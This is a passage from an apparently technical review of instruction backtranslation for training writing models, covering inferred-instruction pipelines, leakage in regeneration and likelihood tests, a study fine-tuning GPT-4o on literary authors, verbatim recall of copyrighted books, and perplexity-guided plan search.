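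One possible explanation is that the I-ORPO model learned to recognise GPT-4-turbo's edits, since the same procedure produced the corrupted instructions in the training and test sets. The two models also differ in their training instructions, as well as their loss. Pham and colleagues put a single constraint in each instruction for I-ORPO, but varying numbers in those for the fine-tuned model.

### Adding the details a model would miss

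Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, used the forward model's failures to decide which details an instruction needed. Their method, AIR, starts with a short inferred instruction for a web document and repeats three steps up to five times:

1. The model that they want to improve answers the current instruction.
2. A larger model compares this answer with a cleaned-up version of the document and identifies a requirement that the answer doesn't meet.
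3. They add that requirement to the instruction.

A labeller that reads only the document has to guess which of its features the instruction should mention. AIR's comparison finds the features that the forward model would leave out if the instruction didn't mention them.

Liu and colleagues tested this on FollowBench, a set of prompts with several conditions each. The score is the share of prompts on which the answer meets every condition. When the larger model added constraints without comparing anything, a trained Llama 3 8B scored 47.2%. Comparing the answer with one of the larger model's own raised this to 51.2%, and comparing it with the document raised it to 52.3%. For a second version of Llama, the three scores were 47.6%, 50.6% and 54.2%. Using a human document as the reference text instead of a machine-written one therefore added 1.1 points for the first model and 3.6 for the second.

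In AIR, the larger model writes a new answer to the finished instruction, and this answer replaces the document as the training target because the document was not written to meet the added constraints. AIR is therefore a form of distillation in which human text helps to shape the instructions.

*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 237,340 examples from the humanities and social sciences. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, cleans up each web document, then writes a single instruction that must cover the document's field, genre, length, main content, key points, structure and narrative voice. The model also invents a *persona*, a description of the kind of writer who should answer.

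In their printed example, the document is a web page promoting a self-help programme. The instruction first gives the model the role of "a compassionate guide specializing in emotional intelligence". It then lists the programme's four skills, the page's comparison with a four-legged stool, its special term for listening to one's heart, and the order in which to discuss these points. It ends with a request for about 413 tokens, "matching the length of the original document".

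So one instruction reveals the page's central image, specifies a length in a unit almost no user would think in, and refers to a document the forward model can't see. Peng and colleagues had told the labeller to avoid such references, and the pair also passed a later check for them.

### Human ratings and model scores

For MURI, Köksal and colleagues had to infer instructions in languages that no labeller handled well. They translated each document into English, had a model write an English instruction for it, and translated only the instruction back. The original document, used as the output, stays as a native speaker wrote it, so any translation errors appear only in the instruction.

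Native speakers of 13 languages each rated 100 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between instruction and text averaged 0.75, ranging from 0.55 for Korean to 0.85 for Vietnamese. Translation should have mattered little for English, which still scored 0.74, so most of the mismatch probably comes from the web pages and the labeller. About 9% of the instructions weren't phrased as a question or request. The rate was 60% for Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, and averaged 5% across the other twelve languages.

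Ratings like these, and the annotators' check of Suri, measure whether the text contains what the instruction asks for, not how much of the text the instruction gives away, so the leaking request for the boat passage would get full marks.

Model scores are cheaper than human ratings and make it easier to compare the models that infer instructions. Köksal and colleagues took Dolly, a dataset in which people wrote both the instructions and the answers, and had several models infer an instruction from each answer. Llama 3 70B then compared each inferred instruction with the human-written one. It rated the inferred instruction at least as good in 55.5% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 63.2% for Llama 2 13B, 67.6% for Llama 2 70B and 69.7% for Mixtral 8x7B.

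Stronger labellers thus write requests that a model judge scores higher, but those requests are hardly any closer to what people had written. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.400 with the smallest Llama to 0.427 with the largest. Köksal and colleagues chose Mixtral based on this comparison. They didn't train a forward model on each labeller's instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much, if at all, the higher-scoring instructions improve the trained model.

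### Why regeneration tests favour leakage

*BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares most of its pipeline with HSS-Synth, checks each inferred instruction with a *regeneration test*. A model answers the instruction without seeing the document, and a judge model compares the new text with the original. The judge decides whether the texts agree in their core content and key points, and whether the instruction covers the essential information without referring to the source. Peng and colleagues keep the pair only if both answers are yes.

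This test catches some real errors, because if the original text doesn't answer the instruction, the new text will probably be about something else. But it also rejects good open requests. "How do I make leek and potato soup?" would produce a competent recipe that doesn't mention the grandmother and might use a blender, and a strict judge would find that the key points differ. An instruction that listed every ingredient and step, or even contained the whole recipe, would pass easily.

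An instruction can also pass a regeneration test because the text is predictable. A generic article on the benefits of exercise needs only a short request, because most models would make the same points without being told to. The test therefore selects for instructions that leak the text's content and for texts that a model could have written anyway. Both are bad for anyone who wants human text because it contains choices a model wouldn't make.

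Likelihood tests have the same weakness. Suppose a developer scores an instruction x for a known text y by log p(y | x), the log of the probability that a model generates the text given the instruction. An instruction containing a copy of y would get the highest score. Suri's ranking test reduces this problem by comparing two instructions of similar length, but an altered detail is still easier to detect if the correct instruction repeats the text's wording. Pham and colleagues say they have not yet studied the overlap between instruction and text.

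Bayes' rule suggests what is missing:

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

The last term is the same for every instruction for a given text. The best instruction therefore depends on both how well it predicts the text and p(x), the probability that a user would type it. Likelihood tests use only how well it predicts the text. Including p(x) would discourage copying, since quoting an unusual sentence makes the text more probable but the request less probable by about as much. This would require a good model of real requests, and in practice developers have used simpler safeguards. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested explanations of code by regenerating the code from them, they deleted long copied stretches and limited the explanations' length.

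A regenerated answer can also share the original's key points, and so pass a regeneration test, but be written in a quite different style. The HSS-Synth team had GPT-4.1 apply their version of the test to 1,000 pairs made from tidied documents, and 95.9% passed. But when Peng and colleagues used a language model to map the texts by meaning and style, the originals and the regenerated answers formed two separate clusters.

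In BridgeAlign, Peng and colleagues also scored both texts on a 12-part rubric for readability, depth and what they call human touch. The regenerated text scored higher than the human one in 77.6% of cases and lower in 15.7%. They think this is partly because the web documents were noisy and partly because Qwen3-30B, which both wrote the regenerated text and judged it, overrated its own writing.

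They then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the human text in every pair, and its average score on writing benchmarks fell from 64.5 to 62.0. When they trained it to prefer whichever text had scored higher on the rubric, the average rose to 65.8. Other models score those benchmarks, so the result may partly reflect a shared bias toward machine prose. It is still a reason not to assume that the human text is always the better answer to an inferred instruction.

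### What happens when only the instructions change

Experiments that measure how far instruction quality limits the method are rare. They would label the same human texts with better and worse instructions, train the same model on each version and compare the results. The two clearest examples come from neighbouring fields, and both found small effects. Sennrich and colleagues compared back-translation systems, and Yang and colleagues compared inferred and human bug reports, using training outputs written by another model.

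For open-ended text, several published comparisons look like the right experiment until one checks what else changed:

| Comparison | Effect | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, HSS-Synth: detailed instructions with personas instead of short requests | Average benchmark score from 37.6 to 51.3 | A model wrote new answers to the detailed instructions |
| Peng and colleagues, HSS-Synth: adding the regeneration test as a filter | From 51.3 to 55.2 | Which documents and answers remained |
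| Liu and colleagues: three rounds of added constraints | FollowBench from 46.4% to 54.5% | A new answer for every new instruction |
| Liu and colleagues: a labeller with 72 billion parameters instead of 14 billion | FollowBench from 57.7% to 59.1% | The labeller also wrote the answers |
| Pham and colleagues: corrupted instructions added to training | Constraints met from 67% to 68% | The loss, and the number of constraints per instruction |

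The labeller comparison would be the most useful if it isolated the labeller's effect, but it also includes better-written answers. A labeller with 32 billion parameters did best, at 60.1%, so results did not improve steadily with labeller size even with that added advantage. In the HSS-Synth filter comparison, two long-context benchmarks account for well over half of the improvement, and the writing score rose by only 2.2 points.

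Other work changes the outputs by design. In one experiment in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, a chat model wrote a new answer to every instruction. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that refining an instruction raises the scores of both the best and the worst of several sampled answers, with the largest gains for poor instructions. This is good evidence that an existing model gives better answers to clearer requests, but it doesn't show whether a clearer request makes a fixed human text a better training example.

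The constraint method of Qi and colleagues comes closest, because it adds detail to requests and leaves the answers unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a Llama model trained on 10,000 of the resulting examples scored 39.9% on FollowBench, slightly below its starting score of 41.0%. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same answers with their original, shorter requests, so it can't isolate the effect of the constraints. A model trained on Suri scored only 3.2% in the same tests. Its AlpacaEval answers had an average length of 29, against 1,017 for the model it started from, so something probably went wrong in that run.

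Liu and colleagues' results can also be read the other way round, to see how much the outputs matter. They began with a Llama 3 8B model that had already had some instruction training, then trained it on 10,000 pairs of each kind. The scores are length-controlled win rates on the later version of AlpacaEval:

| Instruction | Output | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 5.2% |
| Initial | Web document, unchanged | 1.1% |
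| Initial | Web document, rewritten | 9.0% |
| Initial | New answer by a larger model | 18.0% |
| After one round of refinement | New answer by a larger model | 21.6% |
| After three rounds | New answer by a larger model | 20.7% |
| After five rounds | New answer by a larger model | 20.8% |

Changing the output but not the kind of instruction shifted the score by about 17 points. Refining the instructions, with new answers to match, added 3 or 4 points. The runs may differ in which documents they used, and AlpacaEval's judge favours assistant-like answers, so the table doesn't show whether human prose is good. On FollowBench, where the prompts contain many conditions, refinement added about 8 points. For a general assistant, though, the poor fit between web documents and assistant answers looks like a much bigger problem than the wording of the instructions.

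No comparable estimate exists for stories and essays. If the outputs are already good and suit the kind of request, the inferred instructions could matter relatively more, because fewer of the remaining errors would come from the outputs.

### When errors in the instruction are tolerable

A reasonable argument against worrying so much about instruction quality is that the forward model never learns to write the instructions, so it can still learn to write well if the text is good. The small effects in translation support this argument.

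This holds best when the error produces an instruction no user would type. One of MURI's German instructions is about chronic over-acidity of the body, but the translation system rendered part of it as a made-up compound meaning something like chronic over-saturation. The text paired with it is still ordinary German about acidity. A few thousand such errors probably do little harm beyond wasting those training examples.

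It also holds when errors are unrelated to the content of the texts. If a labeller omits the requested length from a random tenth of its instructions, the training data still contains plenty of instructions whose requested length matches the text. But if the labeller omits the length only for long texts, the model learns that an unspecified length means a long answer, and more data from the same labeller strengthens that association. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues gained nothing from adding more unfiltered web pairs.

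The argument fails when the instruction is a normal request but doesn't match its output. In MURI, "What is Clickfunnels?" is paired with a text that begins with a jumble of search terms about a cartoon, so the model learns to answer a sensible question with that jumble. The argument also doesn't cover leakage, because a leaking instruction isn't noisy; it describes the output accurately but leaves the model too little to do.

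In MURI's own tests, human outputs with imperfect instructions did not always produce the better model. Köksal and colleagues trained separate models for ten languages with little data, using up to 15,000 examples from MURI or from Aya, whose examples in those languages were translations. MURI did slightly better on a classification test, scoring 36.3% to Aya's 35.1%. On open-ended requests, a judge preferred the MURI models' answers to human ones 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the Aya models and 3.8% for models trained on both. These rates are all very low, and the judge read English translations of the answers, which would hide much of the benefit of idiomatic writing. Still, the rates do not support the idea that authentic outputs make up for other flaws in the data.

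### The gap to what users really ask

Length is the easiest difference to measure between inferred and real requests, but it isn't the main one. Peng and colleagues measured average input lengths of 253 tokens for HSS-Synth, 120 for their reproduction of LongForm, and 400 for WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's average is probably higher because users paste in emails, drafts and documents for the model to work on, which inferred instructions for finished texts don't include.

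The larger difference is that a labeller has read the text and describes what is there, while a user writes before any text exists, often without having decided on a structure, a point of view or an ending. Users also know things that the finished text may not show. Someone asking for the piece about the boat might add that it is for their father's retirement party, that he will be in the room, and that it mustn't mention the divorce. A writer who followed those instructions perfectly could have produced the passage above, but no labeller, even one using a stronger model, could infer the party or the divorce from it, because the text contains no evidence of either.

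So the training data for a forward model trained only on inferred instructions rarely mentions purposes, audiences or things to avoid. Benchmarks may not reveal this gap. FollowBench, for example, tests instructions that combine explicit conditions, and these resemble AIR's output much more than they resemble ordinary messages. Training on 10,000 real ShareGPT conversations left the FollowBench score of Liu and colleagues' Llama model unchanged at 41.0%, while AIR raised it to 50.7%.

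Developers can partly close the gap with little extra effort by training the forward model on requests with different levels of detail. Pham and colleagues did this in their ordinary fine-tuning run by varying the number of constraints. For the boat passage, a developer might pair the same 100 words with the balanced request in one example and with "Write something short about my dad selling his boat" in another.

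## 2025 to 2026: training on literary books with inferred content descriptions

The most direct test of instruction backtranslation on open-ended writing is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, was fine-tuned on published literature to imitate 30 living authors. Readers then compared its writing with imitations by trained human writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same comparison with fewer general readers and adds interviews with 21 of the writers.

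### From books to training pairs

Chakrabarty and colleagues bought e-books of each author's works, ranging from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words that make sense on their own. They then prompted GPT-4o to describe in detail what happens in each passage, mention the characters, state whether the narration is in the first or third person, and keep to the order of the sentences.

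They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. The instruction in each pair asks for an excerpt of a certain length about the described content, in the author's style and voice. The output is the author's unaltered passage.

One of their examples is a passage of about 435 words by the French writer Annie Ernaux, in which a girl comes home from Mass, her parents quarrel over lunch and her father attacks her mother. GPT-4o's description, about 170 words long, gives the main events in order but leaves out the cakes from the baker, the comedy programme on the radio and the way the mother circles the kitchen. Ernaux's narrator states bluntly that her father tried to kill her mother, but the description softens this to an attempt to "harm" her.

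That is about 2.5 words of output for each word of instruction, compared with more than ten in Suri. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CAIR's, used almost the same labelling prompt on other books and measured how much the descriptions revealed about their passages. On average, a description included 57% of the names in its passage and 20% of the other substantial words.

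The description specifies what happens in the text, which would be severe leakage for most purposes but is deliberate here. The forward model then mainly has to learn how the author would tell it. This makes the task more like translation from a bland summary into the author's prose. The finding that translation systems can work with mediocre source text therefore probably applies better here than to short requests such as "Write something about food."

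Training on one author at a time also avoids the mixed styles of web data. Every output in a model's training set is by the same person, so the model defaults to that author's style. Humpback's filter, by contrast, gave lower scores to personal experience and opinion, which are much of what makes Ernaux's passage worth imitating.

### The contest with human writers

The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all of them current or former students on MFA programmes, the main graduate training for creative writers in the United States. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, including the 30 chosen for fine-tuning. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, notes on the author's style that English PhD students had helped prepare, and a detailed description of the content of a real passage, then wrote up to 450 words on that content. They earned $75 for each excerpt they wrote and had no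 time limit.

The machine-written excerpts came from two conditions:

- **Prompting:** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers, with no extra training. Each model wrote one excerpt per author, giving 150 pairs of human and machine excerpts.
- **Fine-tuning:** Each of the 30 author-specific models wrote one excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues paired it with all three human imitations of that author, giving 90 pairs.

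Readers judged the pairs without knowing who or what had written them. When judging writing quality, they saw only the two excerpts, and when judging style, they also saw the real author's passage. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers with college degrees came from Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. On each question, three experts and about 20 general readers judged every pair, for a total of 10,920 judgments.

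### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds in its favour are p / (1 − p), and the odds in favour of the human excerpt are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio divides the AI's odds by the human's:

OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favours AI. Because of the square, these ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. A ratio of 8.16 corresponds to readers choosing the AI excerpt 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human one. Chakrabarty and colleagues give these percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the formula gives the ones for prompting:

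| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: chose AI | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The experts went from clearly preferring the human excerpts to preferring the fine-tuned models' excerpts. Their preference on quality was modest, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. Their preference on style was much stronger, which makes sense because the models had trained most directly on style.

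General readers already slightly preferred the prompted excerpts for quality, and fine-tuning widened that lead. They agreed with one another much less than the experts did. Agreement (kappa) on the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts was 0.12 among general readers and 0.67 among experts. One general reader's choice is therefore a poor guide to another's, though the low kappa doesn't make the average preference wrong.

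Three experts judged each pair of human and AI excerpts, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon used the majority vote as the result. On quality, the human excerpt won 82.7% of pairs when a prompted model wrote the AI excerpt, but the AI excerpt won 62.2% when a fine-tuned model wrote it.

### What the readers noticed

The change shows clearly in how readers judged imitations of one passage by Tulathimutte, in which a man called Kant comes out as gay by email and feels oddly let down when everyone takes it well. All three expert readers preferred a human imitation to one by prompted GPT-4o. They objected to GPT-4o's strained comparisons, including one between the weeks after the email and an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and to its ending, which explained what the text had already made clear.

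All three experts then preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human excerpt. The model's version was cruder, funnier and full of internet slang, and the experts praised its distinctive narrative voice. A general reader preferred the human excerpt because the model's conversational style was hard to follow. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that this difference was common, with general readers tending to mention flow and clarity, while experts wrote more about point of view, imagery and precise choice of detail.

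Pangram, a tool for detecting AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% (one out of 30) of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither result proves that the writing is good, since a text can be unlike typical AI prose and still be dull.

With prompted text, the experts were less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram scored as more likely to be machine-written. The three stylistic features that the researchers measured explained only about a quarter of this link, so the experts were evidently reacting to much else. Clichés, one of the three, accounted for about 16% of the link, and after fine-tuning their contribution was indistinguishable from zero. General readers did not penalize machine-sounding text, whether it came from prompted or fine-tuned models.

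Models trained on a large body of work did no better against the human writers than models trained on a small one, and the correlation between corpus size and the gain from fine-tuning was below 0.1. A few hundred passages could be enough to teach a model an author's voice, or GPT-4o's initial training could have already included these authors' work, so that a little fine-tuning was enough to make it write like them.

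### What the contest does and does not test

The result is good evidence that a model trained on human literary text with inferred descriptions can write short passages that skilled readers like. It is better evidence about writing than LongForm's overlap scores or Humpback's win rates, because people read the excerpts and gave reasons for their choices. The outputs needed no rewriting into an assistant's style, which would have removed the qualities the readers praised.

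However, the contest tests how well a writer can render given material in a given voice. The prompt for the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* supplies a phone call from a gym, a friend lost after the September 11 attacks, the purchase of a combined television and video recorder, and footage of a woman leaping from a tower. It even includes the narrator's reaction, which is more admiration than grief. The writer still has to find sentences, small details and a rhythm, which is a real part of the craft, but doesn't have to invent a story or decide what it is about.

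A 450-word excerpt also doesn't test plot, structure or the ability to keep a reader interested for 300 pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues reasonably argue that voice and quality at this length are the building blocks of longer work, but many people who can write a good page can't write a good novel.

The test also suited the fine-tuned models because it gave them a detailed, ordered description like those they had trained on, which numbered in the thousands in some cases. A user who types "Write something short about my dad selling his boat" provides little detail or order, and the test does not show how the models would respond.

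Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 28 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their comparisons on quality, and 29 did so on style. But each model contributed only one excerpt, which was used in all its comparisons, and about seven in eight judgments came from general readers. The 72 judgments of each excerpt are good evidence about that excerpt but weaker evidence about what its model would write next time. The agreement across 30 authors makes the overall result more convincing than any single author's score.

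Several other differences between prompting and fine-tuning could have affected the results:

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o only |
| Authors | 50, living and dead | 30, all living |
| Access to the author's work | 20 excerpts and notes on style | The author's collected books, without the test passage |
| Text processed per author | Baseline | 583 times as many tokens on average |
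| Correction of the output | None described | GPT-4o fixed errors, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies |

The researchers excluded each test passage from the training data, but not necessarily the rest of its book. For example, they trained Tulathimutte's model on other parts of the book that contains the passage about Kant. In rare cases, a generated excerpt copied the original or omitted some of the required content, and the researchers replaced it with a new one. An expert's comments on one of the human excerpts quote the misspelling "fanatasizing", so those excerpts apparently weren't cleaned up in a comparable way.

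The experiment can't isolate the value of the inferred descriptions because Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a model on the same passages with vaguer descriptions, or with only the author's name and a word count. They also did not train one on machine-written answers to the same descriptions, which would have shown how much the human outputs contributed.

The study also didn't compare the excerpts with the real authors' writing because, Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain, readers might have recognised the originals or found them online. It therefore shows that readers preferred the models to MFA writers imitating somebody else, but not that they would prefer the models to Ernaux or Moshfegh, or to the MFA writers working in their own voices. The prompted models all date from 2024, so their poor showing with experts is weak evidence about what prompting can achieve in 2026.

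### Verbatim recall of copyrighted books

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, once fine-tuned to turn descriptions into passages, reproduced large parts of some copyrighted books word for word. They tested the models on 81 such books by 47 authors, and no book was in the fine-tuning data for its own test.

In the worst cases, the reproduced text covered about 90% of a book, and the longest unbroken run exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and no run was longer than 26 words.

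These figures need some care. A word of the book counts as covered if it falls within a matching run of at least five words, after the removal of phrases that also appear in the description. The researchers pooled the matches from 100 outputs for every description, so no single output contains anything like 90% of a book. Most of the covered words are also in short runs:

| | Trained on another author's books | Trained on the same author's other books |
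|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of a book | 48.5% | 35.2% |
| Share of covered words in runs of 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| In runs of 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| In runs of 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| In runs of 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Some five-word matches may be ordinary phrases, which are more likely to turn up over 100 attempts, but these can't explain the whole increase from 7.4% and certainly can't explain the long runs. In GPT-4o's outputs, runs of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*.

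The average is higher for models trained on another author's books, but the two columns use different test books, and those in the first include many bestsellers. Books with more ratings on the reading site Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (a rank correlation of 0.70). Popular books are more likely to appear online, in whole or in part, so their sentences may appear many times in a model's training data.

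The reproduced text must have come mainly from the models' initial training, since the tested books were absent from the fine-tuning data. Further tests support this. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, had about the same effect as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had far less effect.

Liu and colleagues also examined a large Llama model that Meta had released in versions from before and after instruction training. Coverage reached 92% in the earlier version, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction training, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. So instruction training had mostly suppressed the memorised text without removing it.

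The leaking descriptions don't seem to be why the models reproduced text. Across more than 73,000 combinations of passage and model, a description's similarity to its passage in wording or meaning had almost no correlation with how much text the model reproduced.

### How much of the good writing could be recall

If GPT-4o has memorised parts of these authors' books, and fine-tuning makes it easier for the model to reproduce them, readers in the contest with human writers may have been praising the authors' own sentences.

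Chakrabarty and colleagues checked whether excerpts from the fine-tuned models copied the original books. The excerpts had ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23 against the original passages, which indicates limited overlap in wording. They also searched each excerpt for phrases from any of the same author's books. Matching phrases made up at most 10.2% of an excerpt, with a median of 3.6%, and five of the 30 excerpts had none. Some of the matching words were also in the description, so any writer working from it might have used them.

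Direct copying therefore can't explain most of the readers' preference. The low overlap is compatible with the large coverage figures because overlap was measured on a single excerpt from each model, while coverage combines 100 outputs for every passage in a book.

But the check isn't complete. The excerpt in the style of Colson Whitehead has 30 matching words in only two phrases, so at least one is 15 words or longer. The researchers searched only the imitated author's books, but Liu and colleagues found that training on one author can lead a model to reproduce text by others. In their tests, about 40% of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one described, so comparing an output only with the described passage would miss them.

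Recall can also be too brief or too loose for a search to find. In Moshfegh's original, the friend at the gym asks, "Can we talk later?" The description doesn't include the question, but prompted GPT-4o produced exactly those words. It may have memorized them, or they may just be a likely thing for someone at a gym to say on the phone.

The human writers may also have been remembering the novel. The description doesn't name the shop where the narrator buys the television, but one writer chose Best Buy, as Moshfegh did. Two writers described a shoe coming off as the woman falls, which is in the novel but not in the description. The fine-tuned model sent the narrator to Circuit City and made the woman barefoot. At least on these details, the model's version is further from the original than theirs.

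A broader kind of recall is harder to rule out. GPT-4o may have learned how these authors write before fine-tuning, from their books, reviews of them and other writers' imitations. That would fit the finding that two books work about as well as 22. If so, the inferred descriptions did more to help the model use a voice it had already learned than to teach it a new one. The clearest test would be to fine-tune on a skilled but unpublished writer, whose work could not have been in the model's original training data. If the model still learned the voice from a few hundred passages, the case for the method would be much stronger.

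### The copyright argument

Both findings bear on whether training on copyrighted books is legal in the United States. The main question is whether the copying counts as *fair use*, which depends partly on its effect on the market for the original work. Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, co-wrote both papers.

Copyright doesn't protect an author's style, so an imitation that copies no sentences may itself be legal. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the harm comes from copying books to train a model that produces cheap substitutes for them. They put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, compared with $25,000 for one of their human writers. They think training a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not be fair use, but that general-purpose training has a better claim to it.

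The preference results give this argument some support, but they don't measure sales. Readers compared short excerpts without knowing where they came from, and the $81 covers only raw text, not editing or planning a whole book. People also buy novels because of who wrote them. One writer Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed doubted that anyone wants a novel credited to a machine.

The recall finding supports a more conventional complaint, that the models can reproduce the books. In two 2025 cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges accepted training on books as fair use. An important factor was the lack of evidence that the models' outputs reproduced those books. Liu and colleagues argue from their results that models do store copies and that developers' safeguards against reproducing them are inadequate.

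The same finding means that developers using instruction backtranslation can't prevent a model from reproducing other people's copyrighted books just by training it on books that are out of copyright or that they have permission to use. A developer who checks the outputs only against the fine-tuning data wouldn't notice the copying.

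## 2025 to 2026: using the known text to score plans and new writing

The literary models learned by reproducing authors' passages. Developers can also use a known text to score a model's own writing, such as a plan or a new story.

They need such scores for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes several attempts at the same request and training makes the better attempts more probable. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 0, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version training makes the third attempt more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and each of the others less probable, with a weight of 0.25. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. An arithmetic problem can be scored against its correct answer, and a programming task may have tests, but a request for a story has neither.

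### Demonstration, reference text and answer key

A known text can play three roles in training:

- As a *demonstration*, it is an output for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning uses texts this way.
- As a *reference text*, it gives developers something to compare a new attempt with, or to test a plan against.
- As an *answer key*, it decides whether an attempt is right, and any attempt that disagrees with it is wrong.

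A known story is only one of many acceptable answers, so it can't be used as an answer key. Given the balanced request for the boat passage, another writer might have the buyer come to the house while the father mows the lawn, and never mention a tide table. That piece could be better than the original while sharing only its subject. Adding "He was heartbroken" to the end of the original would spoil it but leave its wording nearly unchanged. A score based on overlap would therefore be higher for the spoiled copy than for the new piece.

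*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing generated chapters with the real chapters of the same novels. Of four versions of the model, the one readers liked least shared the largest proportion of its wording with the real chapters (a ROUGE-L precision of 0.308). The version they liked most scored 0.306.

A known text is still evidence of what a competent writer chose to do. Researchers have tried several ways to turn that evidence into a score without treating the text as the only right answer.

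### Reverse-Engineered Reasoning

*Reasoning models* write out a line of thought before they answer. Writers rarely publish the thoughts behind a finished story, just as they rarely publish a request for it. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, therefore inferred the thoughts from the text:

1. They collected requests with good outputs. Some were prompts and stories from a Reddit forum, chosen partly by upvotes. Others were out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, for which GPT-4o inferred requests from the opening paragraphs. The rest came from existing datasets.
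2. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, read each request together with its known text and wrote an initial plan, in the form of a person thinking aloud.
3. The model then revised the plan one segment at a time. It again had the known text in front of it, and wrote several candidates for each segment.
4. For each candidate, they measured the perplexity of the known text given the request and the revised plan. They kept whichever version of the segment gave the lowest perplexity, including the existing one if no candidate beat it.
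5. They stopped when the perplexity reached a target or the search ran out of rounds.
6. They discarded plans that repeated themselves or were still weighing up options in the last tenth.

This gave 20,000 plans for about 16,000 requests. Wang and colleagues added public reasoning examples from mathematics, coding and science, bringing the total to 37,000. They used these to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a plan and then the text, and called the result DeepWriter-8B.

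The method uses the known text as a reference when searching for a plan and as a demonstration during fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. The known text isn't always human-written, since one source was WildChat, where ChatGPT wrote the answers.

### How a plan can win by leaking the text

For a request x and known text y, the search looks for the plan z that gives the lowest perplexity:

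z* = argmin_z PPL(y | x, z)

PPL(y | x, z) = exp( −(1/N) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, z, y_<t) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and y_<t is everything before token t. Suppose the boat passage has 120 tokens, and the search is revising a segment about the father's feelings. The numbers below are invented:

| Version of the segment | Effect on the passage | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "I should show that he minds." (existing) | – | 14.0 |
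| "I should show that he minds by how he hands the boat over, and let nobody mention it." | Every token becomes 5% more probable | 13.3 |
| "He could explain the choke twice, then check the tide table and say 'High water at six.'" | Ten tokens go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 | 10.1 |

In the last row, the log-probability of each of the ten tokens rises by log 50, or 3.91. Averaged over all 120 tokens, the gain is 0.326 per token, which multiplies the perplexity by e^−0.326, or 0.72. The search picks this version by a wide margin because it quotes the passage, although the second version contains better advice for a writer.

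Only the wording of the prompts discourages plans that give away the text. The planning prompt has the model state that it will not copy the solution, and the editing prompt asks for a draft that is neither vague nor a direct copy. Wang and colleagues report that the search lowered perplexity for the vast majority of texts and tended to make the plans longer. Both would happen whether the plans became better reasoned or just revealed more of the text.

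Leakage probably does less harm in a plan than in an instruction, though. The probability of the plan and text together splits into two parts:

log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

A user supplies the instruction, but the model has to write the plan itself. If the tide table is in the plan, the model still has to learn to come up with such details, but at the planning stage. The search doesn't account for that difficulty because it scores only the last term. The greater danger is that the plan gives no real reason for the choice. Its author had already seen the ending, so a phrase like "Hmm, maybe a tide table" imitates deliberation that never took place.

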